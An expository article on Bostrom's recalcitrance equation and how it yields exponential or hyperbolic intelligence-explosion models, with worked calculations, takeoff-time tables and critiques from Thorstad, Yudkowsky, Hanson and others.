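# Recalcitrance and the hyperbolic model of an intelligence explosion

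## The rate equation and the kinds of growth it can produce

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines become able to improve machines, each improvement speeds up the next, and machine ability climbs far past the human level in a short time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "recalcitrance" in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe how hard it is to make a system more capable. His model of an intelligence explosion consists of one short equation. Under one pair of assumptions, the equation yields hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

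The classic statement of the idea behind the model is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes alongside the argument. Parts of this process now exist on a small scale. The philosopher Toby Ord lists AI systems that have found a more efficient way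 to multiply matrices and that help write the code of new AI systems.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Good offered no growth model. His argument doesn't specify how long each step takes or whether the steps get larger or smaller. A series of machines with abilities 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... improves at every step but never reaches 2. So even if each machine can build a better one, an explosion doesn't follow without some account of rates.

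### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's account is that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's capability, expressed as a single number, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimisation power, which Bostrom describes as "quality-weighted design effort", so an hour from a good engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. R is recalcitrance, the amount of this effort needed to raise capability by one unit from its current level.

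Someone learning Italian can serve as an analogy for the machine. I is the number of words she knows, O is the number of hours she studies each day, and R is the number of hours she needs to learn one new word. At two hours a day and a tenth of an hour per word, she learns 2 / 0.1 = 20 words a day. Doubling her hours or halving the time per word would double that rate. Both O and R can change as she learns. Once she can read novels, she picks up words from them as well as from her lessons, so her progress increases O. R could fall because words built from roots she already knows take less time to learn, or rise because the rare words left for last take more.

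Bostrom makes the same allowance for machines. Often the easiest improvements come first and recalcitrance rises as they run out, but some improvements make later ones easier. He compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges go in quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), which argues against Bostrom, wrongly states that he does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence, which the jigsaw passage covers. The paper's complaint that Bostrom supplies no units for any of the three quantities is fairer. Bostrom himself calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify them.

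Without independent measurements, the equation is closer to a definition than to a law. If recalcitrance is calculated by dividing the effort going into a system by the system's rate of improvement, no observation can contradict the equation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, calls it "true by definition". But claims about how O and R change as the system improves can be true or false, and all the model's predictions about the speed of an intelligence explosion come from such claims.

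### Sources of effort and the crossover

Bostrom splits optimisation power by where it comes from:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The first term is the work the system does on itself or on designing its successor, which Bostrom treats as the same thing. The second is the work of the project's programmers and engineers. The third covers whatever the project can use from everyone else, such as better chips or new results in computer science. The outside world may have far more talent than the project and still contribute less to the system, because most of that talent is busy with other things. The Manhattan Project was unusual in employing a very large fraction of the world's best physicists. The system's own term is small at first. He expects the other two to grow once a machine reaches roughly human ability, since visible success attracts money, staff and rivals.

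The crossover is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does together, so that O(system) is greater than O(project) + O(world). We can conveniently set I to 1 at that point. A gain in the system's capability raises total effort more as the system's share of that effort grows. Doubling the system's contribution adds one per cent to total effort when its share is one per cent, 50 per cent at the crossover, and nearly 100 per cent far beyond it.

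*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how weak the feedback can be before the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its staff search the web for perhaps only a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 per cent of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of that time, and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, a 10 per cent improvement across all of them might make the staff nearly 10 per cent more productive, and Google would have reached something like a crossover. Plenty of technologies help a little in their own development, but the crossover requires that help to outweigh everything else. This is much harder, and *Superintelligence 6* describes it as hard to imagine even for Google.

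The guide also plots two imaginary projects that start at a tenth the size of the world and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all of its own inputs, while the other relies mostly on the world at first. The self-supplied project takes off far sooner, because every gain increases all of its input. The other has to outgrow the world before it supplies most of its own input.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

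Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the rise from the human baseline to "strong superintelligence". The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in 2014, and strong superintelligence is a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The crossover may occur during takeoff. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone could think that human-level machines are a century away and still expect takeoff to last only a week.

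Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. This leaves out weeks, which he counts as fast in his next chapter. He divides takeoffs this way because their length affects how much people could do in the meantime. In a fast takeoff, almost nothing would matter except preparations already in place. A moderate takeoff would allow some response using existing institutions, but would not leave time to build new ones. A slow takeoff would give governments time to try one approach after another and to negotiate treaties.

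Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* calls his argument for this one of the most controversial in the book and disagrees with it. Bostrom's best-known numerical example, in which capability becomes infinite after 18 months, is a moderate takeoff on his own scale.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

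The time a quantity takes to double is a good way to tell one kind of growth from another. Suppose three systems all start at a capability of 1 and take one year to reach 2.

The first quantity grows linearly, adding the same amount every year: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It takes two years to double from 2 to 4, and four more to double again. The rate equation gives this result when effort and recalcitrance both stay fixed, as with the learner who gains 20 words a day.

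The second grows exponentially, doubling every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). This happens when O / R rises in proportion to I. In Bostrom's simplest case, the machine does all the work of improving itself, its effort equals its capability, and recalcitrance is a constant k. Then dI/dt = I / k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting capability and t is time. Benthall adds a constant amount of outside help to the machine's own effort, and growth is still exponential.

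Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty years. He says this is why most writers on the intelligence explosion have had faster-than-exponential growth in mind.

That faster growth is usually hyperbolic, as in the third system. Its first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so it reaches 2 after 1 year, 4 after 1.5 years, 8 after 1.75 and 16 after 1.875. The rate equation produces this growth when O / R rises with the square of I, so that a system twice as capable improves four times as fast.

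| Capability | Linear (years) | Exponential (years) | Hyperbolic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 |

The times in the hyperbolic column never pass two years. The doubling times 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to exactly two years, so infinitely many doublings occur within that period. The formula is I = 2 / (2 − t), and its denominator reaches zero at t = 2, the finite-time singularity. An exponential curve also passes every number eventually, but it has no singularity because it is finite at every moment.

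Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity. If they ran 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit. But a formula for growth only slightly faster than exponential can have a singularity. If the rate of improvement rises as I to the power 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, and all of them together take about fifteen times as long as the first, so a singularity in the formula can be a long way off. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states the general requirement that growth compound infinitely many times within a finite period. A smooth equation like Bostrom's can meet that requirement because each gain feeds back at once, with no wait for the next machine.

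People who use these formulas do not expect anything to become infinite. Bostrom writes that his assumption about recalcitrance would stop holding as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec, who built a model of this type in 1999, considered the assumptions that produce the singularity too optimistic. One well-known formula of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population rose steeply for a time, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

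A hyperbolic model can be useful even though its last moments are impossible. In the table, the system reaches 1,024 about 17 hours before the singularity, so a formula that broke down there would have been right for nearly the whole two years. The model's usefulness depends on how far up the scale it holds. Thorstad reports that Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Reaching it would take seven to ten successive doublings, and Thorstad objects that the evidence does not support growth sustained over that range.

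### Recalcitrance per unit and per percentage gain

Growth from 1 to 2 and growth from 2 to 4 are the same in relative terms, since both are a gain of 100 per cent. In absolute terms the second is twice as large. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only on the absolute measure, whereas hyperbolic growth accelerates on both. Difficulty has the same two measures. Bostrom's R is the effort that one more unit of capability costs. Proportional recalcitrance is R multiplied by I, and it determines the effort that a given percentage gain costs. Dividing both sides of the rate equation by I shows where it comes from:

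(dI/dt) / I = O / (R × I)

The percentage rate of growth equals effort divided by proportional recalcitrance.

Suppose a team of fixed size doubles the speed of a program every year, from 100 tasks an hour to 200, then 400, then 800. The team adds 100 tasks an hour in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, so each extra task an hour takes a quarter as much work in the third year as in the first. Each doubling still takes one year of the team's work. Whether progress has become easier therefore depends on whether improvement is measured per unit or per doubling. R has fallen in inverse proportion to I, so R × I has stayed constant.

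The choice of measure also changes what "constant recalcitrance" means. If the team always needs a year to add 100 tasks an hour, R is constant in Bostrom's sense. But if it starts at 100 tasks an hour, the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four, and its yearly gains fall from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33.

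## How the model reaches infinity in eighteen months

Bostrom's example begins with a team like the one that doubles its program's speed every year. Each doubling of the system's capability takes the same amount of work, and eventually the system starts to do part of that work itself. Counting from that point, capability doubles in the first 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom gives the equations and these results but not the steps between them. Those steps need only school calculus, and they show what each of the two assumptions contributes.

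### Constant effort from outside

In the passage that Thorstad quotes from the book, Bostrom supposes that effort is "roughly constant" until the system can contribute substantially to its own design. He also supposes that capability doubles every 18 months during this period. Call the outside effort c. A quantity with a fixed doubling time grows in proportion to itself:

dI/dt = kI, where k = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month

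Earlier, k stood for a constant recalcitrance. From here on, it is a growth rate of about 3.85 per cent a month, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time in months.

The rate equation also gives dI/dt = c / R, because all the effort comes from outside. The two expressions describe the same growth, so they must be equal:

c / R = kI, and therefore R = (c / k) × (1 / I)

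Recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability. When capability doubles, the effort needed to add another unit halves. Bostrom writes this as R = 1/I, which amounts to choosing units in which c and k are equal.

With constant effort, this curve gives only exponential growth, so falling recalcitrance is not enough by itself to cause an explosion. The system doubles every 18 months for as long as the assumptions hold. A thousandfold gain takes 18 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 179 months, or just under 15 years.

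Under constant effort, a singularity would require recalcitrance to fall faster than 1/I. Suppose it fell as 1/I², so that each doubling of capability cut the effort needed for the next unit to a quarter. By our arithmetic, a team starting at the same pace would double the system's capability in 13 months and double it again in another 6.5, and capability would reach infinity 26 months after the start. Bostrom does not assume a decline that steep. He describes the 18-month doubling as roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-run trend in computing power per dollar) combined with software progress. Thorstad rejects that reading of history.

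### The system joins in

Bostrom next assumes that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself and that its effort equals its capability, so that O(system) = I. The outsiders carry on supplying c. With recalcitrance still equal to 1/I, the rate equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The crossover comes when I = c. At that point the system matches everyone else's effort, and total effort is twice what it was when the outsiders worked alone. Measuring capability as a multiple of its crossover value sets I to 1 there:

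dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

The 1 inside the brackets is the outsiders' effort, and the I beside it is the system's. The I in front of the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance. Once capability is far above 1, the outsiders' effort makes little difference and the right-hand side is close to kI². A system twice as capable then improves four times as fast, which makes growth hyperbolic.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on the first two doublings. The outsiders alone would take 18 months to double capability. At the crossover, total effort is twice the outsiders' contribution, which would double capability in 9 months if effort stayed constant. By the time capability reaches 2, effort is three times the outsiders' contribution, enough for a doubling in 6 months. The first doubling therefore takes between 6 and 9 months. During the second, effort rises from three to five times the outsiders'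 contribution, so that doubling takes between 3.6 and 6 months.

The exact times come from putting everything that involves I on one side of the equation:

dI / (I(1 + I)) = k dt

The fraction 1/(I(1 + I)) equals 1/I − 1/(1 + I), and its integral is ln(I/(1 + I)). Starting the clock at the crossover, where I = 1, gives

t = 18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)) months

As I increases without limit, 2I/(1 + I) approaches 2. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so t approaches 18 months and never passes it.

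| Capability | Months since crossover | Months for the latest doubling | System's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 80% |
| 8 | 14.9 | 2.7 | 89% |
| 16 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 17.97 | – | 99.9% |

We calculated the solution and the table ourselves, and they agree with Bostrom's figures for the first doubling and the singularity. His 17.9 months for a thousandfold gain should be 17.97. Presumably he dropped the last digit instead of rounding. The difference is only a little over two days, but capability is rising so steeply by then that the formula gives only about a 260-fold gain at 17.9 months. The rest of the example doesn't depend on this figure.

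Most of the growth comes in the last of the 18 months. Capability is 2.4 times its crossover level after nine months, 3.8 times after a year and about 25 times after 17 months. It reaches 1,000 times that level 19 hours before the singularity.

In his warning about physical limits, Bostrom mistakenly refers to "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant". Recalcitrance falls throughout this example, while proportional recalcitrance, R × I, stays constant and the system has more and more effort to spend on each percentage gain.

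### Where the eighteen months come from

Bostrom's model takes 18 months to go from the crossover to infinity because it assumes that capability doubled every 18 months before the crossover. If the outsiders had been doubling capability every T months, the solution would be t = T × log₂(2I/(1 + I)), and the singularity would come exactly T months after the crossover. A project that had doubled capability every five years would therefore take five years to reach infinity, while one that had doubled it every month would take a month. The equations determine the shape of the curve, so the first doubling after the crossover takes about 41.5 per cent of the total time whatever the value of T.

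The result is less sensitive to what the outsiders do after the crossover. If they all stopped work then, the equation would be dI/dt = kI² and the singularity would come after 26 months. If they doubled their effort instead, it would come after about 14. Bostrom expects outside effort to grow, so by his own account holding it constant is a cautious assumption. The formula reaches infinity in all three cases.

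The system doesn't have to devote all its intelligence to improving itself, either. If it uses a tenth, it needs ten times the capability to match the outsiders, which delays the crossover by about 44 months. It then follows the same curve and reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. The more important assumption is that its effort stays proportional to its capability, so that a system twice as capable does twice as much useful research.

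The two halves of Bostrom's example are slightly inconsistent at the crossover. He assumes constant effort before it, but a system whose effort always equals its capability would already supply a third of the total at half the crossover level. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), which compares Bostrom's model with an earlier one, describes a switch between two modes of growth when the first artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad abilities of a person) comes online. Running Bostrom's second equation backwards from the crossover gives a gradual change instead, with the last three doublings taking 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months. If the system's effort grows this way, people watching the project would see its progress speed up years before the crossover.

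### Researchers who run on their own chips

The earlier model is in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Bostrom's notes cite as a similar example. It begins with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends that too, so his income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. He mistakes this for compound interest. If he instead had $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4 per cent a year, and each year's gain would be larger than the last.

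Yudkowsky's test for telling the two situations apart is to give the man an extra $10,000 and see whether his earning power rises as a result. Someone who reinvests half of any money he comes across passes, while someone who buys a single $100 bond every year does not. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) may be able to speed itself up by optimising its own code, but only once, and Yudkowsky compares it to the single bond.

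He then applies the test to Intel, whose engineers already use computers to design chips. He would expect the doubling time of Moore's law to rise from 18 months to 19 if they had to use ten-year-old machines, and to fall to 17 if they received machines from ten years in the future. One commenter replied that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that they could use clusters of the older machines, at a cost Intel would hardly notice. Neither had figures from inside the company, so the size of the effect remained a guess.

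The feedback becomes strong when the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Suppose they need 18 months of their own working time to double a chip's speed. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months. If each small gain in speed takes effect at once, without waiting for a full doubling, the equation is dI/dt = kI² and the singularity comes after 26 months. This is Bostrom's equation without the outsiders. The ten-month difference between the stepwise and smooth versions comes entirely from waiting for each new chip. Ord thinks this delay makes a true vertical asymptote somewhat less likely.

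Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. He said it was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and complained that it leaves out the most interesting part of the subject, because it makes minds faster but not smarter. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the model omits things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that growth does not always accelerate in a loop where every factor increases the next. This happens in Bostrom's equation when the system's effort rises with its capability but recalcitrance stays fixed.

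### Taking the two feedbacks apart

In Bostrom's model, a gain in capability makes the next gain come sooner in two ways. A more capable system supplies more effort, and it takes less effort to improve. Switching each effect on or off from the crossover onwards gives four cases, which all start at a capability of 1 and use the same 18-month figure. We calculated the times, except for Bostrom's results in the last row.

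| Effort | Recalcitrance | Equation | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | Fixed at its crossover value | dI/dt = k | 26 months | about 2,160 years | Linear |
| Outsiders only | Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = kI | 18 months | 179 months | Exponential |
| Outsiders and system | Fixed at its crossover value | dI/dt = k(1 + I) | 10.5 months | 161 months | Exponential |
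| Outsiders and system | Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = kI(1 + I) | 7.5 months | 17.97 months | Hyperbolic |

Each feedback on its own turns linear growth into exponential growth. Together they produce a singularity, because one contributes a factor of I and the other a factor that soon nearly equals I. In the model, a thousandfold gain takes 15 years if recalcitrance falls but the system's own research adds little, and a little over 13 years if the system does contribute to research but improvement stops getting easier at the crossover.

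The third case is a specific version of the one Benthall solves with general constants. It begins faster than the second because the system's arrival has doubled total effort, but the first doubling takes 10.5 months, the second 13.3, the third 15.3 and the fourth 16.5. In the long run the system doubles every 18 months, as it did when people were doing all the work. Its growing effort only replaces the falling recalcitrance that had sustained the earlier progress, so growth slows in percentage terms after the crossover.

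Benthall treats this kind of exponential growth as the intelligence explosion that drives Bostrom's argument. But the numbers in Bostrom's own example give more than 13 years of growth at a falling percentage rate, which the term "explosion" describes poorly. The term would fit better if the doubling time were very short. Bostrom does say that with constant recalcitrance the system might double in "mere seconds" in some scenarios, if growth depended only on software or on resources already available. The speed would then come from the size of the growth rate, and the feedback from effort would only sustain the growth. Thorstad makes the related point that under many assumptions the rate of this exponential growth could be quite modest.

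The same calculation shows a gap in the argument as *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs it. Two of the premises are that effort will grow ever faster after the crossover and that recalcitrance will not rise much before superintelligence. The conclusion drawn from them is that a system at the crossover will become superintelligent within minutes to years. The third case satisfies both premises, but a thousandfold gain takes 161 months. To derive a time from them, one must also know how fast the system is already improving at the crossover or assume that recalcitrance keeps falling.

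Bostrom's general claim is weaker than his best-known example. He offers the trajectories "for illustration only" and claims that the feedback after the crossover tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. The table supports this in both cases. Adding the system's effort cuts the time needed for a thousandfold gain from about 2,160 years to 13 years when recalcitrance is fixed, and from 15 years to 18 months when it falls. A singularity occurs in the model only if recalcitrance falls.

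### Whether capability or the calendar lowers recalcitrance

The step from a steady doubling to R = 1/I also assumes that recalcitrance falls because capability rises. In Bostrom's imagined history, capability rises and the effort required for each unit of improvement falls over the same months. The required effort might be falling because the system is more capable, for instance because a better program is easier to extend. It might also be falling because time is passing and nearby sciences are advancing at their own pace. A record of progress under constant effort would look the same either way.

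Bostrom assumes the first explanation by making recalcitrance a function of capability. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* does the same in its account of the model, writing recalcitrance as R(I), the work needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity in Moore's law. Computing power could be growing exponentially with the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun, or with the time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting, and the historical data fit both. He preferred to explain the growth by researchers' time because of what people already know about causes.

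The two explanations give different results once the system starts to contribute. Suppose recalcitrance halves every 18 calendar months, however capable the system becomes. The first doubling after the crossover then takes 8.8 months, not much longer than in Bostrom's version. But a thousandfold gain takes about 51 months, again by our arithmetic, and the formula never reaches infinity. Growth is still faster than exponential, because effort rises while recalcitrance falls, but the system's extra work no longer makes recalcitrance fall sooner. A singularity at 18 months requires the system's own gains to make its next gains easier.

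### A moderate takeoff

Bostrom's example is a moderate takeoff on his scale only because he assumes that earlier progress also had a doubling time measured in months. The same equations would give a fast takeoff if the doubling time were two days, and a slow one if it were twenty years.

The 18 months cover only part of what Bostrom means by takeoff, which starts at the human baseline, not at the crossover. If a system reached the baseline with a sixteenth of its crossover capability, it would need another 56 months to reach the crossover, even with its own growing contribution. The whole takeoff would then last about six years, which is still moderate. Bostrom describes the thousandfold gain as enough for "speed superintelligence", meaning a mind that can do what a human mind does but much faster. Strong superintelligence might need more than that, but in this formula any further gain,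 however large, would add less than a day.

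## Why hardware and software gains might come easily near human level

A singularity in the 18-month example requires recalcitrance to keep falling as the system becomes more capable. Bostrom gives five reasons to expect machines of roughly human ability to be easy to improve, but most of them concern a stock of unused improvements rather than a continuing fall in recalcitrance. A project could use up such a stock quickly and make a large jump. After that, progress would depend on how hard the remaining improvements were, which can't be predicted from the jump.

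Bostrom does not expect every route to superintelligence to be easy. Better nutrition has already produced most of the gains it can, genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up, and efforts to make organisations work better raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Machines might be easier to improve once they reach human level. Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" that going beyond that level must be harder than reaching it because the starting point is higher.

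### Improving the first brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. To build the first one, engineers would have to scan a brain, perhaps with hundreds of machines, then interpret the images and turn them into a working model. Improving it afterwards would mainly be a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one area of the cortex and see what happened, speed up the code, or replace detailed models of neurons with simpler ones that did the same job. They could also scan people with other talents. Managers would have a lot to learn about organising workers whom they could copy, reset and run at different speeds.

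Bostrom does not quantify these gains. Their size depends on which technology arrives last. If scanning arrives last and computing power is already plentiful, developers will have had little reason to make the emulation efficient, and large improvements may remain. If computing power arrives last, they will probably have made many of those improvements already.

Either way, he thinks recalcitrance may rise again after its initial fall, as the worst inefficiencies disappear and new scans add less and less. A single brain might even be enough, since each copy could train in a different field. Politics could raise or lower the difficulty. Emulations or their supporters might win limits on copying and a minimum wage, or competition might remove such limits.

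Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would be powerful or sustained enough to produce superintelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* questioned the argument's comparison between building an emulation and improving one. Building one may look harder because people have already broken that task into many familiar sub-problems, while nobody has yet listed the difficulties of improving one.

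### Absorbing what people have already written

A system can also improve by learning more, without any change to its basic algorithms. Bostrom calls its stored facts, skills and experiences "content". He imagines a distant descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted information from 500 million web pages with very limited understanding. The descendant reads at the same speed but understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster and remembers better than an adult but knows far less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress. It now knows more than any person and thinks much faster, which makes it at least weakly superintelligent.

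Bostrom calls an unused stock of knowledge a "content overhang". The stock is finite, and the system needs enough memory to hold it. Emulations would inherit some of the limits of human memory and might need redesigning before they could hold it.

Thorstad objects that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's collective knowledge, which has made us only as capable as we are now. This is a good reason to doubt that reading alone could make a machine more capable than humanity as a whole. It is a weaker objection to the example itself, which compares the machine with individual people, none of whom has read the whole library. But Bostrom defines takeoff as ending at strong superintelligence, so reading would account for only part of it. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 6* doubted that reading would achieve even that much, because people become experts through practice and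 setbacks as well as theory.

### Spare computing power

Once the software exists, a project can make it more capable by running more copies, moving it to faster computers, or spreading it over more processors if the work divides up well. Bostrom is less sure whether extra hardware can also make the system think better, and not just faster or in greater numbers.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software is ready. The software could also arrive before the hardware to run it is cheap. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) suggests that an overhang might build up if computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very difficult, so that computers are cheap and plentiful when the breakthrough comes. AIs could then soon outnumber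 people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same money buys ten times as much computing power after a five-year delay in the software, and a thousand times as much after a 15-year delay.

How quickly a project could get more hardware depends on the source. In the short term, twice the money buys or rents twice as many computers. Bostrom estimates that a project whose system runs on one personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. A project already spending $1 billion on computers would need $1 trillion for a thousandfold increase at the same prices. But if many companies wanted to run digital workers, they would bid up the price of computing until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy earned. Custom chips might add a one-off factor of ten to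 a hundred. New factories and better chip technology normally take several years.

Bostrom thinks that buying more computing power "might easily add several orders of magnitude", depending on how much the project used before. Thorstad replies that hardware has already grown rapidly for decades without astronomical gains in intelligence, because intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

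### What a tenfold reserve would add

Suppose that a system reaches the crossover with enough idle hardware available to expand to ten times what it currently uses, and that capability rises in direct proportion to hardware, which is generous on Thorstad's view. Using all the hardware would raise capability tenfold. This is log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 60 months of progress at the rate before the crossover in Bostrom's example. The project would get this gain immediately but couldn't repeat it once the idle hardware was in use.

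The table shows how long the system then takes to reach a capability of 1,000 in the three faster cases from the 18-month example. We calculated these figures ourselves.

| After the crossover | Without the reserve | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only, recalcitrance falls as 1/I | 179 months | 120 months |
| Outsiders and system, recalcitrance fixed | 161 months | 117 months |
| Outsiders and system, recalcitrance falls as 1/I | 17.97 months | 2.45 months |

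The reserve saves 60 months, 44 months and 15.5 months respectively, but it does not change the kind of growth in any of the three cases. Spare hardware moves the system further along the recalcitrance curve without changing its slope, so at a capability of 10, the next unit takes as much effort as it would if the system had got there by research.

A one-off gain could still matter a great deal. Under the same assumption, a thousandfold reserve equals ten doublings, so it would provide all of Bostrom's thousandfold gain without any feedback. A critic who calls the gain one-off must also show that the reserve would be small, or that capability would rise much less than hardware does, to refute the case for a fast or moderate takeoff.

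### A missing insight and a switch to general reasoning

Bostrom's remaining reasons concern algorithms. Programmers might have everything they need for human-level AI except one key idea. While they looked for it, the rest of the system would keep improving, and when they found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. He doesn't estimate how far. He also considers "algorithm overhang", in which people have designed further improvements before the system is ready to use them, but thinks it less likely than a surplus of text or hardware.

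His last case is a system with two parts, one using specialised techniques and the other capable of general reasoning. The system always uses whichever part gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part scores 100 and has stopped improving, while the general part scores 10 and doubles every year under constant effort. The whole system scores 100 for the first 3.3 years, then reaches 160 after four years and 320 after five. Someone who measured only the whole system would see years of effort without progress followed by an annual doubling, and would conclude that recalcitrance had fallen sharply, even though the general part had been equally easy to improve, in percentage terms, all along.

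He adds that people may misjudge the scale of intelligence. He quotes Yudkowsky, who suggests that anything less intelligent than a dull person looks simply "dumb" to us, so we may overlook an AI's steady progress from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee. The AI could then seem to leap when it covered the small distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that in both the two-part system and the misjudged scale, people mistake low recalcitrance for high. These cases explain why progress might look sudden, but not why improvement should become easier. The commenter thought that the missing insight was a real possibility, though rare in large projects, and that the same argument could apply to any technology.

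Thorstad says that the missing insight and the switch to general reasoning merely restate "the core hope" of people who expect an intelligence explosion, because Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely. This criticism is fair with respect to the evidence. But Thorstad describes the switch as a system applying its general reasoning to improving itself, and Bostrom's example includes no self-improvement. It explains how visible progress could start suddenly while the effort applied to the system stays constant. In a note on the "emergent abilities" of AI models, which appear abruptly as the models grow, Thorstad accepts that sharp leaps are theoretically possible, but he thinks someone still has to show why they would be likely to lead to superintelligence.

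### Whether the reserves would last until human level

In the 2014 discussion, one commenter asked why a human-level machine that could read extremely fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The same problem applies to hardware, since if computers are cheap and useful, and can partly make up for poor software, a project should be using a lot of them long before its system reaches human level. These reserves of unread text and unused hardware look enormous only if AI appears "fully formed at human-level". Using them doesn't seem to require human-level intelligence, so developers would probably use each one as soon as they could. The general growth of hardware would continue, but a commenter observed that this helps every software project, not just AI.

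One of several replies in *Superintelligence 6* is that the ability to use a resource might appear suddenly. Perhaps weaker systems cannot really read at all, or the right algorithm differs so much from large-scale machine learning that it does nothing useful until it is complete. The commenter who suggested this admitted that the sudden appearance would still need an explanation that doesn't rely on the overhang. Another reply is that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more computers. This might transform a tiny group in a basement, but it would matter less to a well-funded government project.

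A third commenter argued that the order of events hardly matters. If designers bring a machine to human level only by improving the quality of its thinking, its speed and memory will already be better than a person's, so it will be superintelligent as soon as it reaches that level. With this argument, the commenter gives up the idea that recalcitrance drops after human level, because the machine would already be using those advantages, and people could have watched it gain from them as it improved.

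For text, the way companies now build AI largely supports the objection. Language models learn to read by training on huge quantities of writing from the internet, which is the order of events the commenter described. These models don't fit Bostrom's picture of an AI that understands like a ten-year-old but has not yet visited the library. He also allowed that an AI might have had access to the material but been unable to digest it. A better learner might still get more out of text that its predecessors had already processed, so some content overhang could remain.

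The hardware evidence also mostly supports the objection. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use an estimate from the research group Epoch that the computing power behind leading AI models grew about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a project would use up a tenfold reserve in about 19 months. They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They also suggest that the latest models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of the earlier debate, and no superintelligence had followed.

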